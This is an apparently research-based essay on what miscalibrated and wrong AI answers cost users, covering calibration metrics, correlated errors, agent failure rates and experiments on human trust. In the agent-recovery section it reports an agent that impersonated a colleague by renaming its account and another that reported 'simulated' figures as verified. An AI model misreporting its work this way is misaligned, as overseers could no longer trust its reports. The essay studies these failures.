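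Kalai and colleagues think that penalties matched to real harm would be ideal but impractical for public tests, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. A single firm can avoid much of this difficulty by estimating its own costs. It also needs the model to give an accurate probability that each answer is right, which is harder to achieve. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

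### What misstated confidence costs

Suppose the firm's AI system states 98% confidence in an answer, implying a 2% chance of error, but the true chance is 18%. These figures are close to what Sánchez found for GPT-5.6 Sol on financial questions. Whether the overconfidence costs the firm money depends on the price of checking the answer.

With the $5 check, the threshold is 1.56%. Both 2% and 18% are above it, so the misstatement doesn't change the firm's decision to check. With a $20 check that catches the same share of errors, the threshold is 6.25%. The firm sees 2%, decides a check isn't worthwhile, and acts on the answer.

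| Hypothetical firm: stated error 2%, true error 18% | $5 check | $20 check |
|---|---|---|
| Checking threshold | 1.56% | 6.25% |
| Choice based on the stated error | Check | Act unchecked |
| Best choice given the true error | Check | Check |
| Expected cost of the choice made | $19.40 | $72.00 |
| Expected cost of the best choice | $19.40 | $34.40 |
| Cost of the misstatement | $0 | $37.60 |

The firm with the $20 check expected to lose $8 on this answer, but its real expected loss is $72. The misstatement accounts for $37.60 of that loss, not the full $64 difference, because the firm would have had to pay the other $34.40 even with perfect information.

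When the stated and true error probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the cost of the misstatement is dL multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Here that is $320 × (18% − 6.25%), or $37.60. When they fall on the same side, the cost is zero. The size of the misstatement therefore affects the cost only by determining whether the firm makes the wrong choice.

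A very small change in stated confidence can therefore be expensive. If the system had stated 98.5% instead of 98%, the stated error of 1.5% would have been just below the threshold for the $5 check, so the firm would have skipped even that check and lost $52.60 instead of nothing.

Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. If the system stated an 18% chance of error when the true chance was 2%, the firm with the $20 check would pay for a check it didn't need and lose $13.60 on average. This kind of mistake can never cost more than the $20 price of the check, while overconfidence can cost up to $300 more than checking if the answer is certain to be wrong.

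The system's provider may also gain from misstating confidence. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) models a provider whose interests differ from the user's and who can miscalibrate slightly without penalty. Under certain assumptions, the provider does best by overstating high probabilities and understating low ones.

### Measuring the cost for any user

Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between that confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the firm's system states 98% confidence in every answer and 82% are right, its ECE is 0.16. The ECE is the same whichever check the firm uses, although the misstatement costs nothing with one check and $37.60 per answer with the other.

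In an example from Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), a forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of the days, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half, the forecaster predicts 60%, and it rains on 80% of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the same choices as they would with correct forecasts, so they lose nothing because of the miscalibration.

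Other measures of miscalibration can miss a serious problem. In an example from Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, it never rains on the days when the forecast is 50.01% and always rains on the days when it is 49.99%. Some measures popular in machine learning rate this forecaster as almost perfect, since moving every forecast by 0.01 points to 50% would make it calibrated. The person with the umbrella gets it wrong every single day. (The ECE does catch this, at about 0.5.)

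To measure the harm directly, researchers ask how much better a user could have done in hindsight. Swap regret is the most a user could have gained, on average, by consistently replacing each action with another. For the firm with the $20 check, replacing every "act unchecked" with "check" would have saved $37.60 an answer, so that is its swap regret. In symbols, over T decisions:

- swap regret = the maximum, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) Σ [U(σ(aₜ), θₜ) − U(aₜ, θₜ)]

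Here aₜ is the action the user took at decision t, θₜ is what turned out to be true, and U is the payoff. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if swap regret is zero for every user who takes its forecasts at face value, whatever their payoffs and options.

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, or CDL, covers all of these users in one number. For each possible decision problem, they compare what a user earns by trusting the stated probabilities with what the same user would earn if each stated probability were replaced by the true frequency. The CDL is the largest such gain over all problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that:

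- ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

A firm can use the upper bound to turn a published ECE into a limit on its own losses. For the hypothetical firm, the expected cost of an answer ranges from nothing, when it acts on a right answer, to $400, when it acts on a wrong one. With an ECE of 0.16, misstated confidence can't cost it more than 2 × 0.16 × $400 = $128 an answer. The actual costs of $0 and $37.60 are far below this because the bound has to hold for every possible user. A firm with a perfect check that cost just over $8 would come closer to the bound, losing almost $64 an answer, because it would skip the check when the stated error was 2%.

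*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) introduced a weaker standard of the same name. It compares the user's results with what they would have earned from a forecaster who gave the same overall average every time. A system can pass this test and still be badly calibrated, like Hu and Wu's example of a forecaster who says 75% whenever the event is going to happen and 25% whenever it isn't.

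Suppose the hypothetical firm, whose check costs $5, had an AI system like this. The system states 75% for half its answers, which are all right, and 25% for the other half, which are all wrong. The firm would check the first group and take the second to the consultant, at an average cost of $23.50 an answer. If the system had said 50% for everything, the firm would have sent every question to the consultant and paid $42 an answer. The system therefore looks excellent under U-calibration. But the firm wastes $5 on each answer in the first group, which never needs a check. With correct probabilities it would pay an average of $21, so its swap regret is $2.50 an answer.

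### Guarantees over many decisions

A forecaster who learns after each forecast whether it came true can reduce the loss from miscalibration over time. Hu and Wu designed an algorithm whose expected CDL after T forecasts is at most a constant times (log T)/√T. The bound holds for every user at once, even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses the outcomes to maximize the loss.

The algorithm chooses each forecast from a fixed set of probabilities. For each probability, it tracks whether past forecasts have been too high or too low, and it chooses the next forecast partly at random to keep these errors small. The randomness is essential because an opponent who could predict each forecast exactly could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry whenever it was above. The remaining errors do little harm because, for any one user, only errors near that user's threshold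 can change a decision. For the same reason, the CDL can shrink faster than the ECE, which counts every error in full.

Hu and Wu don't give the constant, so we can't use their result to put a dollar figure on the firm's 1,000 answers. It does show that going from 1,000 forecasts to 100,000 cuts the limit on the average cost to about a sixth, although the limit on the total cost grows about seventeenfold.

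For U-calibration, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that does slightly better, with an average regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. They also show that training a forecaster to get a good Brier score can't guarantee good results for every user. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, show that low swap regret doesn't require full calibration. Forecasts only need to be right on average within each group that leads a user to the same action. The firm with the $20 check acts on every answer with a stated confidence above 93.75%, so it needs the average stated error rate for that whole group to be accurate, even if answers at 95% are right slightly more often than those at 97%.

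These guarantees apply to specially designed forecasting algorithms that are given every outcome. A chatbot that writes "98% confident" isn't running one. The firm could in principle run one alongside the chatbot, but it would have to find out whether each answer was right, which can take months, as it did for Moffatt.

Measuring whether a system has a low CDL is also hard. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated forecaster who almost never gives the same probability twice. With only one outcome for each probability, someone looking back can always find a better response to every forecast, so the measured CDL stays above 0.11 however large the sample is, even though the true value is zero. The paper's solution is for users to round the probabilities before acting on them. A firm that treats 97.2% and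 97.4% as the same number can collect enough outcomes to learn how often answers with that probability are right, and it loses little by ignoring the difference.

### If users don't respond optimally

All of these results assume that users believe the stated probability and choose the best action for it, but real users may do neither. Accurate confidence saves money only if it changes what users do. If the AI system accurately stated 82% confidence and an employee who could run the $20 check acted on the answer without running it, the firm's expected loss would be $72, the same as when the system overstated its confidence.

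Roth and Shi relax this assumption in part of their work by letting users choose at random, with better options more likely. This fits economic models in which people make slight errors. It covers an employee who occasionally misjudges a close call, but not someone who never looks at the confidence level or has no idea how large a loss a wrong answer would cause.

Users can also do better than the assumption allows. Hu and Wu point out that someone who has seen enough forecasts and outcomes can work out the actual probability that corresponds to each forecast. If the firm knew from its records that answers given with 98% confidence were right 82% of the time, it could plan for an 18% error rate and avoid the $37.60 loss without changing the AI system.

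### Why calibrated systems still lose money

Perfect calibration removes the loss from misstated confidence, but the answers are still sometimes wrong. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a calibrated forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on half of the days and 80% on the other half. Someone who uses these forecasts as well as possible still makes the wrong decision about an umbrella on one day in five. That person's swap regret is zero, because no other way of using the forecasts would have worked better.

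The expected loss from a calibrated system depends on how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the firm, with its $5 check, can choose among three systems, each perfectly calibrated and wrong 5% of the time.

One system states 95% confidence in every answer. The firm checks everything, at a cost of $9 an answer.

Another AI system gives 99% confidence for nine answers in ten and 59% for the tenth. A 1% error probability is below the checking threshold, so the firm acts on the 99% answers without checking them and loses an average of $4 on each. It checks the 59% answers, at a cost of $37.80 each. Across all answers, the average cost is $7.38.

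The last system reports 100% confidence when it is right and 0% when it is wrong. The firm acts on the right answers at no cost and takes the other 5% of its questions to the consultant. It pays an average of $2.10 per answer, all of it to get answers the system didn't have.

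## How do losses add up over many uses?

If the hypothetical firm's employees act on all 1,000 of their AI answers in a year without checking, the expected loss of $20 an answer adds up to $20,000, from an average of 50 errors. Multiplying like this works even if one error makes others more likely, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values:

- E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ]

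Here Xᵢ is the loss from answer i, which is zero if the answer is right.

The actual loss varies from year to year. If the errors are independent and each costs exactly $400, the firm will make between 37 and 64 errors in about 95% of years, and lose between $14,800 and $25,600. The average is then a good guide to any single year. But other patterns of loss can have the same average even though the loss in almost every year is far from it.

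### Rare, large losses

Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost the firm $50 each and the other one costs $35,050. The mean cost per error is still $400. Each answer now has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a large loss, so the chance of a year without one is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61%.

| Large losses in a year (hypothetical firm) | Share of years | Approximate total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | $2,500 |
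| One | 30% | $37,500 |
| Two or more | 9% | $72,600 or more |

The yearly loss is almost never close to $20,000. Large losses make up 1% of errors but 88% of the expected cost. Checking every answer saves the firm an average of $11,000 a year. Most years have no large loss, though, and in those years the firm would spend about $5,500 if it checked every answer, more than twice what it would lose by not checking.

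Insurers handle this with a frequency-severity model, also called a compound model. It treats the number of losses in a year, N, and the size of each loss, X, as separate random quantities. The year's total, S, is the sum of N losses. If the sizes don't depend on each other or on N, then:

- E[S] = E[N] × E[X]
- Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. When every error costs $400, Var(X) is zero and the standard deviation of the firm's annual loss is about $2,760. With the rare $35,050 losses, the standard deviation is about $24,800, and nearly 99% of the variance comes from differences in the sizes of the losses. A more precise error rate would therefore hardly help the firm predict next year's total.

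Real losses come in more than two sizes. Actuaries often describe large losses with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A common choice is the Pareto distribution, where the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α for any x above a minimum, m. If the firm's severity had a minimum of $133 and an α of 1.5, the mean would again be $400, but half of all errors would cost less than $212. Losses above $13,300 would make up one error in 1,000, or about one every 20 years, yet they would account for 10% of the expected cost. The variance of this distribution is infinite, so a standard deviation is useless for setting a budget. If α were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite too.

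Some evidence suggests that the sizes of AI mistakes have heavy tails. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Half the answers were off by a factor of about 70 or more. The average miss was 3.65 orders of magnitude, about twice the median, and the worst was 142 orders of magnitude. The size of a mistake may differ a lot from the size of the loss it causes, because people are unlikely to act on a figure that is off by 142 orders of magnitude but can easily miss a price that is wrong by 30%.

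### Errors that occur together

Suppose every error costs $400 again, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 answers are wrong, and otherwise they are all right. This could happen if they all depend on one tax rule. The expected loss is still $20,000, but the firm loses nothing in 95% of years and $400,000 in the other 5%.

Most real cases lie somewhere between this and complete independence. If n answers each have error probability p, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the number of errors is:

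- Var(N) = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the firm's annual loss from $2,760 to about $9,100, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to $27,700. Even a small correlation has a large effect because it adds up over every pair of answers, and 1,000 answers contain almost half a million pairs.

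Errors can be correlated just because people ask similar questions. Suppose the firm's questions fall into 20 kinds, with 50 questions of each, and the AI system gets each kind either always right or always wrong. If it has a 5% chance of getting each kind wrong, the firm has a 36% chance of losing nothing, a 38% chance of losing $20,000, and a 26% chance of losing $40,000 or more. These losses won't average out over the years, because as long as the system and the questions stay the same, a firm that loses money one year will lose the same amount every year until someone notices.

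### One model, the same mistake

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906. At that level, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. Each error had a part shared by all of the model's answers to that question and a random part that differed between answers. Averaging removes only the random part, which was small. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared part of the error unchanged.

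Models also repeat wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested 12 models on 1,700 questions, changing the order of the options. Depending on the model, 12% to 27% of the questions received the same wrong answer in every order. Larger commercial models may behave similarly, but the evidence is limited. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model repeated its original mistake in all three further attempts for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

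Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes errors rarer but more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with reasoning turned on and off, leaving them otherwise unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of hard science questions, for example, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. But the share of problems on which a model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. The gain in accuracy probably matters more to users, though the errors that remain are the ones they are least likely to catch by asking again.

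All of these results are about repeated answers to one question. Most of a firm's questions will differ, and Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found little sign that one model's errors on different questions occur together. He had small models answer the same sets of questions 30 to 100 times, then looked for groups of questions that tended to be right or wrong on the same attempts. He found none in 12 runs where each answer had its own random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Groups did appear when all the questions in an attempt shared a seed or a set of worked examples. One model was copying the answer letters from the examples. A firm that puts the same instructions before every question might link the model's errors in a similar way.

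Ali's test would probably miss a cluster of only nine questions. More importantly, it can't detect a gap in a single model's knowledge, because a model that hasn't learned a rule gets the question wrong on every attempt. He looked for such gaps by comparing 24 models, but apart from differences in overall skill, he found mostly a tendency to pick certain answer letters. This makes it less likely that large blocks of unrelated questions go wrong together. But a firm that asks 50 times about a rule the model hasn't learned could still get 50 wrong answers.

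### Different models, the same mistake

A firm could ask several models and act on the majority answer, which works well if the models make different mistakes, but often they don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

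*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one.

AI models also tend to make the same errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. That applies to humans too, so it can't easily explain the whole difference.

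*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a broader objection. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects, which depends on how hard the questions are. If a few questions are very hard, most models will get them wrong for that reason alone. The paper's results changed drastically with the assumptions about difficulty and the choice of models and questions. This makes it hard to tell whether models share a hidden flaw, but it matters less to the firm, because a second model that fails on the same hard questions is a poor safeguard whatever the cause.

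It is also unclear whether better models are always more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that AI-written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models had more distinct patterns of failure. These findings don't necessarily conflict with results from multiple-choice questions, because a program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers.

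A firm can reduce the overlap in its models' errors by choosing models that write less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar the writing of 38 models was by compressing their responses together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On their measure of shared errors, zero means that two models agree no more than chance would predict. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and the least similar pairs scored 0.086, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

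Shared errors matter most to someone who bears the losses of many users. A hypothetical insurer covering 100 firms like this one would expect to pay out $2 million a year. If all the errors were independent, the total would rarely differ from that by more than about $55,000. If the firms all used the same model and there were a 5% chance each year that all their answers would be wrong together, the insurer would pay nothing in 95% of years and $40 million in the other 5%. Covering more firms would not then make its losses more predictable.

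### When a large loss ends further use

Adding up expected losses assumes that the firm stays in business long enough to use the next answer. If a loss of $35,050 would force the firm to close, then in the earlier version, where one error in 100 costs that much, the firm has a 61% chance of surviving one year of unchecked answers and an 8% chance of surviving five. The average loss of $20 an answer is misleading here because it combines many profitable years with a loss that the firm can't recover from.

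The usual formula still works if severity includes everything the firm would lose by closing. Suppose closing would cost the owners another $200,000, and the consultant who serves as the firm's fallback makes mistakes with the same mix of severities.

| Option (hypothetical firm) | Cost per answer without closure | Chance of a large loss per answer | Expected cost of closure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
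| Act on the AI answer unchecked | $20 | 0.05% | $100 | $120 |
| Check the AI answer first | $9 | 0.01% | $20 | $29 |
| Ask the consultant | $42 | 0.03% | $60 | $102 |

When the firm could survive any loss, acting on the answers unchecked cost less than half as much as asking the consultant. Now that a loss could close the firm, acting unchecked is the most expensive option. The ranking changes once closing would cost the owners more than $110,000. A company with large reserves can therefore reasonably take a risk that a small one should avoid, even with the same system, questions and error rate.

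A firm can also survive a large loss but stop using AI because of it. Suppose 100 firms start acting on unchecked answers and each gives up AI after its first large loss. After five years, about eight would still be using it, and they would have lost only about $2.50 an answer. A survey of current users would therefore understate the expected cost by seven-eighths.

### When each answer feeds the next

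So far, each wrong answer has caused a separate loss. But AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, use their earlier answers to produce later ones, and a single error can spoil the whole result. If each step is right with probability a, and errors are independent, the chance of a run of n steps without an error is:

- aⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, this falls below one half at 69 steps. At the hypothetical firm's 95%, it takes only 14.

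If the firm's 1,000 answers were the steps of 50 runs of 20 steps each, 36% of the runs would be free of errors and about 32 of the 50 would fail. There would still be 50 wrong answers on average, but some would fall in the same run. If each failed run cost $400, the firm would lose about $12,800 a year, less than when every wrong answer caused its own loss. If each cost more than about $620, the firm would lose more than before.

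The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared a similar model with data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and related fields, and recorded how long each took a human. Ord's model measures a task's length by this human time and assumes a constant hazard, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success. Each agent also has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

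For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in METR's tests at the time, the half-life was 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks and a 99% success rate only on tasks of under a minute. METR's own estimate for 80% was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. Ord hadn't tested the fit formally, and he called the evidence "merely suggestive". Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the prediction was about 6%. One possible reason is that people fix their earlier mistakes.

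A good fit also wouldn't prove that errors accumulate. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative model that fits about equally well, in which a task's length works like an opponent's rating in chess. An agent might fail a ten-hour task because the task contains one very hard problem, not because 600 minutes of work give it more chances to make a mistake.

Later analysis of METR's data favoured a hazard that declines as tasks get longer, and Ord has since accepted that it probably isn't constant. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton used a formula with an extra parameter, κ, where the hazard is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is below 1. The best agents had values of about 0.6 to 0.9, and humans about 0.37. For a given half-life, a declining hazard means that agents succeed more often on long tasks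 and less often on short ones than they would with a constant hazard. With a κ of 0.7, an agent completes 32% of tasks twice as long as its half-life, instead of 25%, but it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks about 1/420 as long as its half-life, instead of 1/69.

### Agents that don't recover

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the opposite, that the risk of failure at each step rises during a run. Mittal tested nine models on artificial tasks, such as following a hidden chain in which each link reveals where to look for the next. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the formula aⁿ fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But on the hidden chain, success often fell much faster than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs, so the formula predicts 76% for sixteen steps, but the model succeeded in only 13%. DeepSeek-V3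 fell from 67% to 27%, compared with a predicted 45%. Each figure seems to rest on only about 15 runs, and most of these models were already old in 2026.

Mittal's main evidence for a rising hazard is that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Accuracy could also fall this way if the risk of a new error stayed constant but agents rarely recovered from their first one, because more runs would be off track by the later steps. Mittal's projections for real work are even less reliable. The paper gives an average accuracy of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging over tasks of very different difficulty could produce the 42% figure, though the paper doesn't give that explanation.

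The evidence for poor recovery is stronger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

The researchers also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify the distances to gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and reported them as verified anyway. In 34 runs an agent responded to a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully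 removed the error. The new plan was often still based on the false belief that had caused the problem.

These figures make recovery look rarer than it is, because the sample includes only failed runs, and a run in which an agent fully corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded. A language model did the classification, and no human checked its consistency. When the researchers compared its results with earlier human labels for 88 of the runs, the model had placed the crucial error within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

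### Correcting errors along the way

The system around an agent can correct its errors, so the agent doesn't have to. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of finishing without an error would be practically zero.

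The researchers made a separate request to the model for every move, giving it a strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system made every move correctly. If voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that a step comes out right is:

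- 1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time and an answer is accepted once it leads by three votes, about one step in a billion goes wrong. The lead needed for a given chance of overall success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step.

This shows that long chains don't have to fail, but the puzzle is unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy, and a model needs to see only the current position of the disks to choose the next move. Other tasks may require knowing more about earlier steps. Mittal found that agents' success fell faster when they could see less of their own history.

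The votes also have to be fairly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. Repeated errors were more common when the researchers kept long and badly formatted replies.

Slips in carrying out a known procedure seem random enough for voting to remove them, but the experiments with repeated questions found that errors from gaps in knowledge often aren't. If the hypothetical firm used the same voting rule on its 1,000 separate answers, and all its errors were random slips, it would go from 50 errors a year to about one every seven years. If half of the errors were mistakes that the system repeats every time, about 25 a year would remain, and the firm would still lose $10,000 a year. Voting would save nothing if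 the system repeated all of them every time.

Real tasks usually mix both kinds of error, and for most work nobody has measured the proportions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict an agent's reliability. A firm that wants to know how often its own 20-step runs fail will have to run some and count the failures.

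## Do users learn from experience which answers to doubt?

Most people who use a chatbot never count its errors, as a firm testing one can, but they might still learn from experience when to doubt it. If they did, confident wrong answers would do less harm over time even if the system never improved. In experiments, people do learn something when they find out immediately whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, they can keep trusting a system that has been wrong every time.

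### Five conversations with a bad advisor

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were so hard that students got only about half of them right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message and answered again after each conversation.

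The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students were told the correct answer after every conversation. In the last conversation, 95% followed the advisor that had always been right, 80% followed the one that had been right half the time, and 61% followed the one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference to whether students followed the advisor.

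These students were discussing questions they had felt unsure about, which made it easy to change their minds. The third experiment, with 420 students, removed this explanation by making the last question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the false answer to this question. Students received either feedback or no feedback, at random.

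| Students who accepted the false answer in the last conversation | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The advisor's bad record didn't hurt it, and probably didn't help it either, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Students who had seen the advisor proved right four times gave up a correct answer more often (67%) than those who had seen no proof either way. Feedback protected people from an advisor that was always wrong, but seems to have made them more vulnerable to the first mistake of one that had always been right.

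Students without feedback often doubted the advisor's false answers. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet this didn't make them more sceptical by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found something similar among people who were at least 90% sure of a judgement and barely changed it when an AI system contradicted them. On the next question, they moved towards the system's recommendation by only 0.7 percentage points less, after adjusting for differences between people and rounds.

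People trusted the model from the start, and most of what they learned was to trust it less. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, gave them all feedback, and compared the language model with human advisors. In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisors persuaded 50%. The model persuaded 90% after four correct answers and 55% after a mixed record.

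These results have several limitations. The model argued for false answers because the researchers told it to, and ordinary errors may be less persuasive. Participants earned nothing for being right. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and the finding about missing feedback comes only from students at one American university. An advisor that is always wrong is also an extreme case, since it makes as many errors in four conversations as a system with a 5% error rate makes in 80 answers on average. Such frequent errors should be easier to notice, so it is more worrying that students without feedback kept trusting the model and less impressive that those with feedback became warier.

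### After the errors stop

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, every participant got immediate feedback, and participants trusted the AI too little. They saw 60 questions with invented premises, so they couldn't know the answers. For each question, a simulated AI system gave an answer and a confidence level. Participants judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, then found out whether they had won.

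In the control group, the system was right 70% of the time. Every answer with confidence above 55% was right, and every answer with confidence below 45% was wrong. (The researchers call these answers calibrated, but strictly speaking, the high confidence levels were too low.) Another group played the same game, except that after the tenth question the system gave five wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence. It then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions.

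Over those 45 questions, the control group earned 5.2 cents a round and the other group earned 4.0, a difference of 54 cents a person. This excludes any losses on the five wrong answers, which came before the 45 questions. The other group earned less because they bet less on a system that was working normally again and judged its answers less accurately.

A third group instead saw five correct answers given with low confidence, and then earned 4.2 cents a round. Their bets fell less than those of people who saw confident errors, but they still earned much less than the control group.

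The researchers then varied the number of confident wrong answers:

| Confident wrong answers | Participants | Earned per round | Average bet, up to / after round 40 | Correct judgements, up to / after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 5.3¢ | 6.6¢ / 6.8¢ | 92% / 92% |
| 1 | 27 | 4.8¢ | 6.2¢ / 6.4¢ | 87% / 88% |
| 3 | 39 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ / 5.9¢ | 84% / 82% |
| 5 | 30 | 4.0¢ | 5.4¢ / 5.3¢ | 86% / 90% |
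| 7 | 30 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ / 5.5¢ | 80% / 86% |
| 9 | 30 | 2.9¢ | 5.6¢ / 5.8¢ | 72% / 84% |

These earnings are counted from the 19th round, which probably explains why the control figure is 5.3 cents rather than 5.2. Earnings generally fell as the number of errors rose, but people who saw three errors earned more than people who saw one. Bets also fell furthest after five errors, not nine. With about 30 people in each group, some of this variation is bound to be noise.

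The earnings after three errors also seem high given that group's average bet and accuracy. If people bet the same amount whether they are right or wrong, their expected earnings are the average bet multiplied by the difference between the shares of right and wrong judgements. For this group, that gives 5.9 × (0.83 − 0.17), or 3.9 cents, far below the reported 5.0. For every other group, the same calculation comes within about a third of a cent of the reported figure. Perhaps these 39 people were unusually good at betting more when they were right, or perhaps the figure is a mistake. Replacing 5.0 with 3.9 would remove most of the irregularity.

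By this rough calculation, smaller bets account for about 70% of the shortfall after five errors. After nine errors they account for only a third, and the rest comes from worse judgement. Judgement partly recovered, rising from 72% to 84% in the group that had seen nine errors, but bets hardly recovered.

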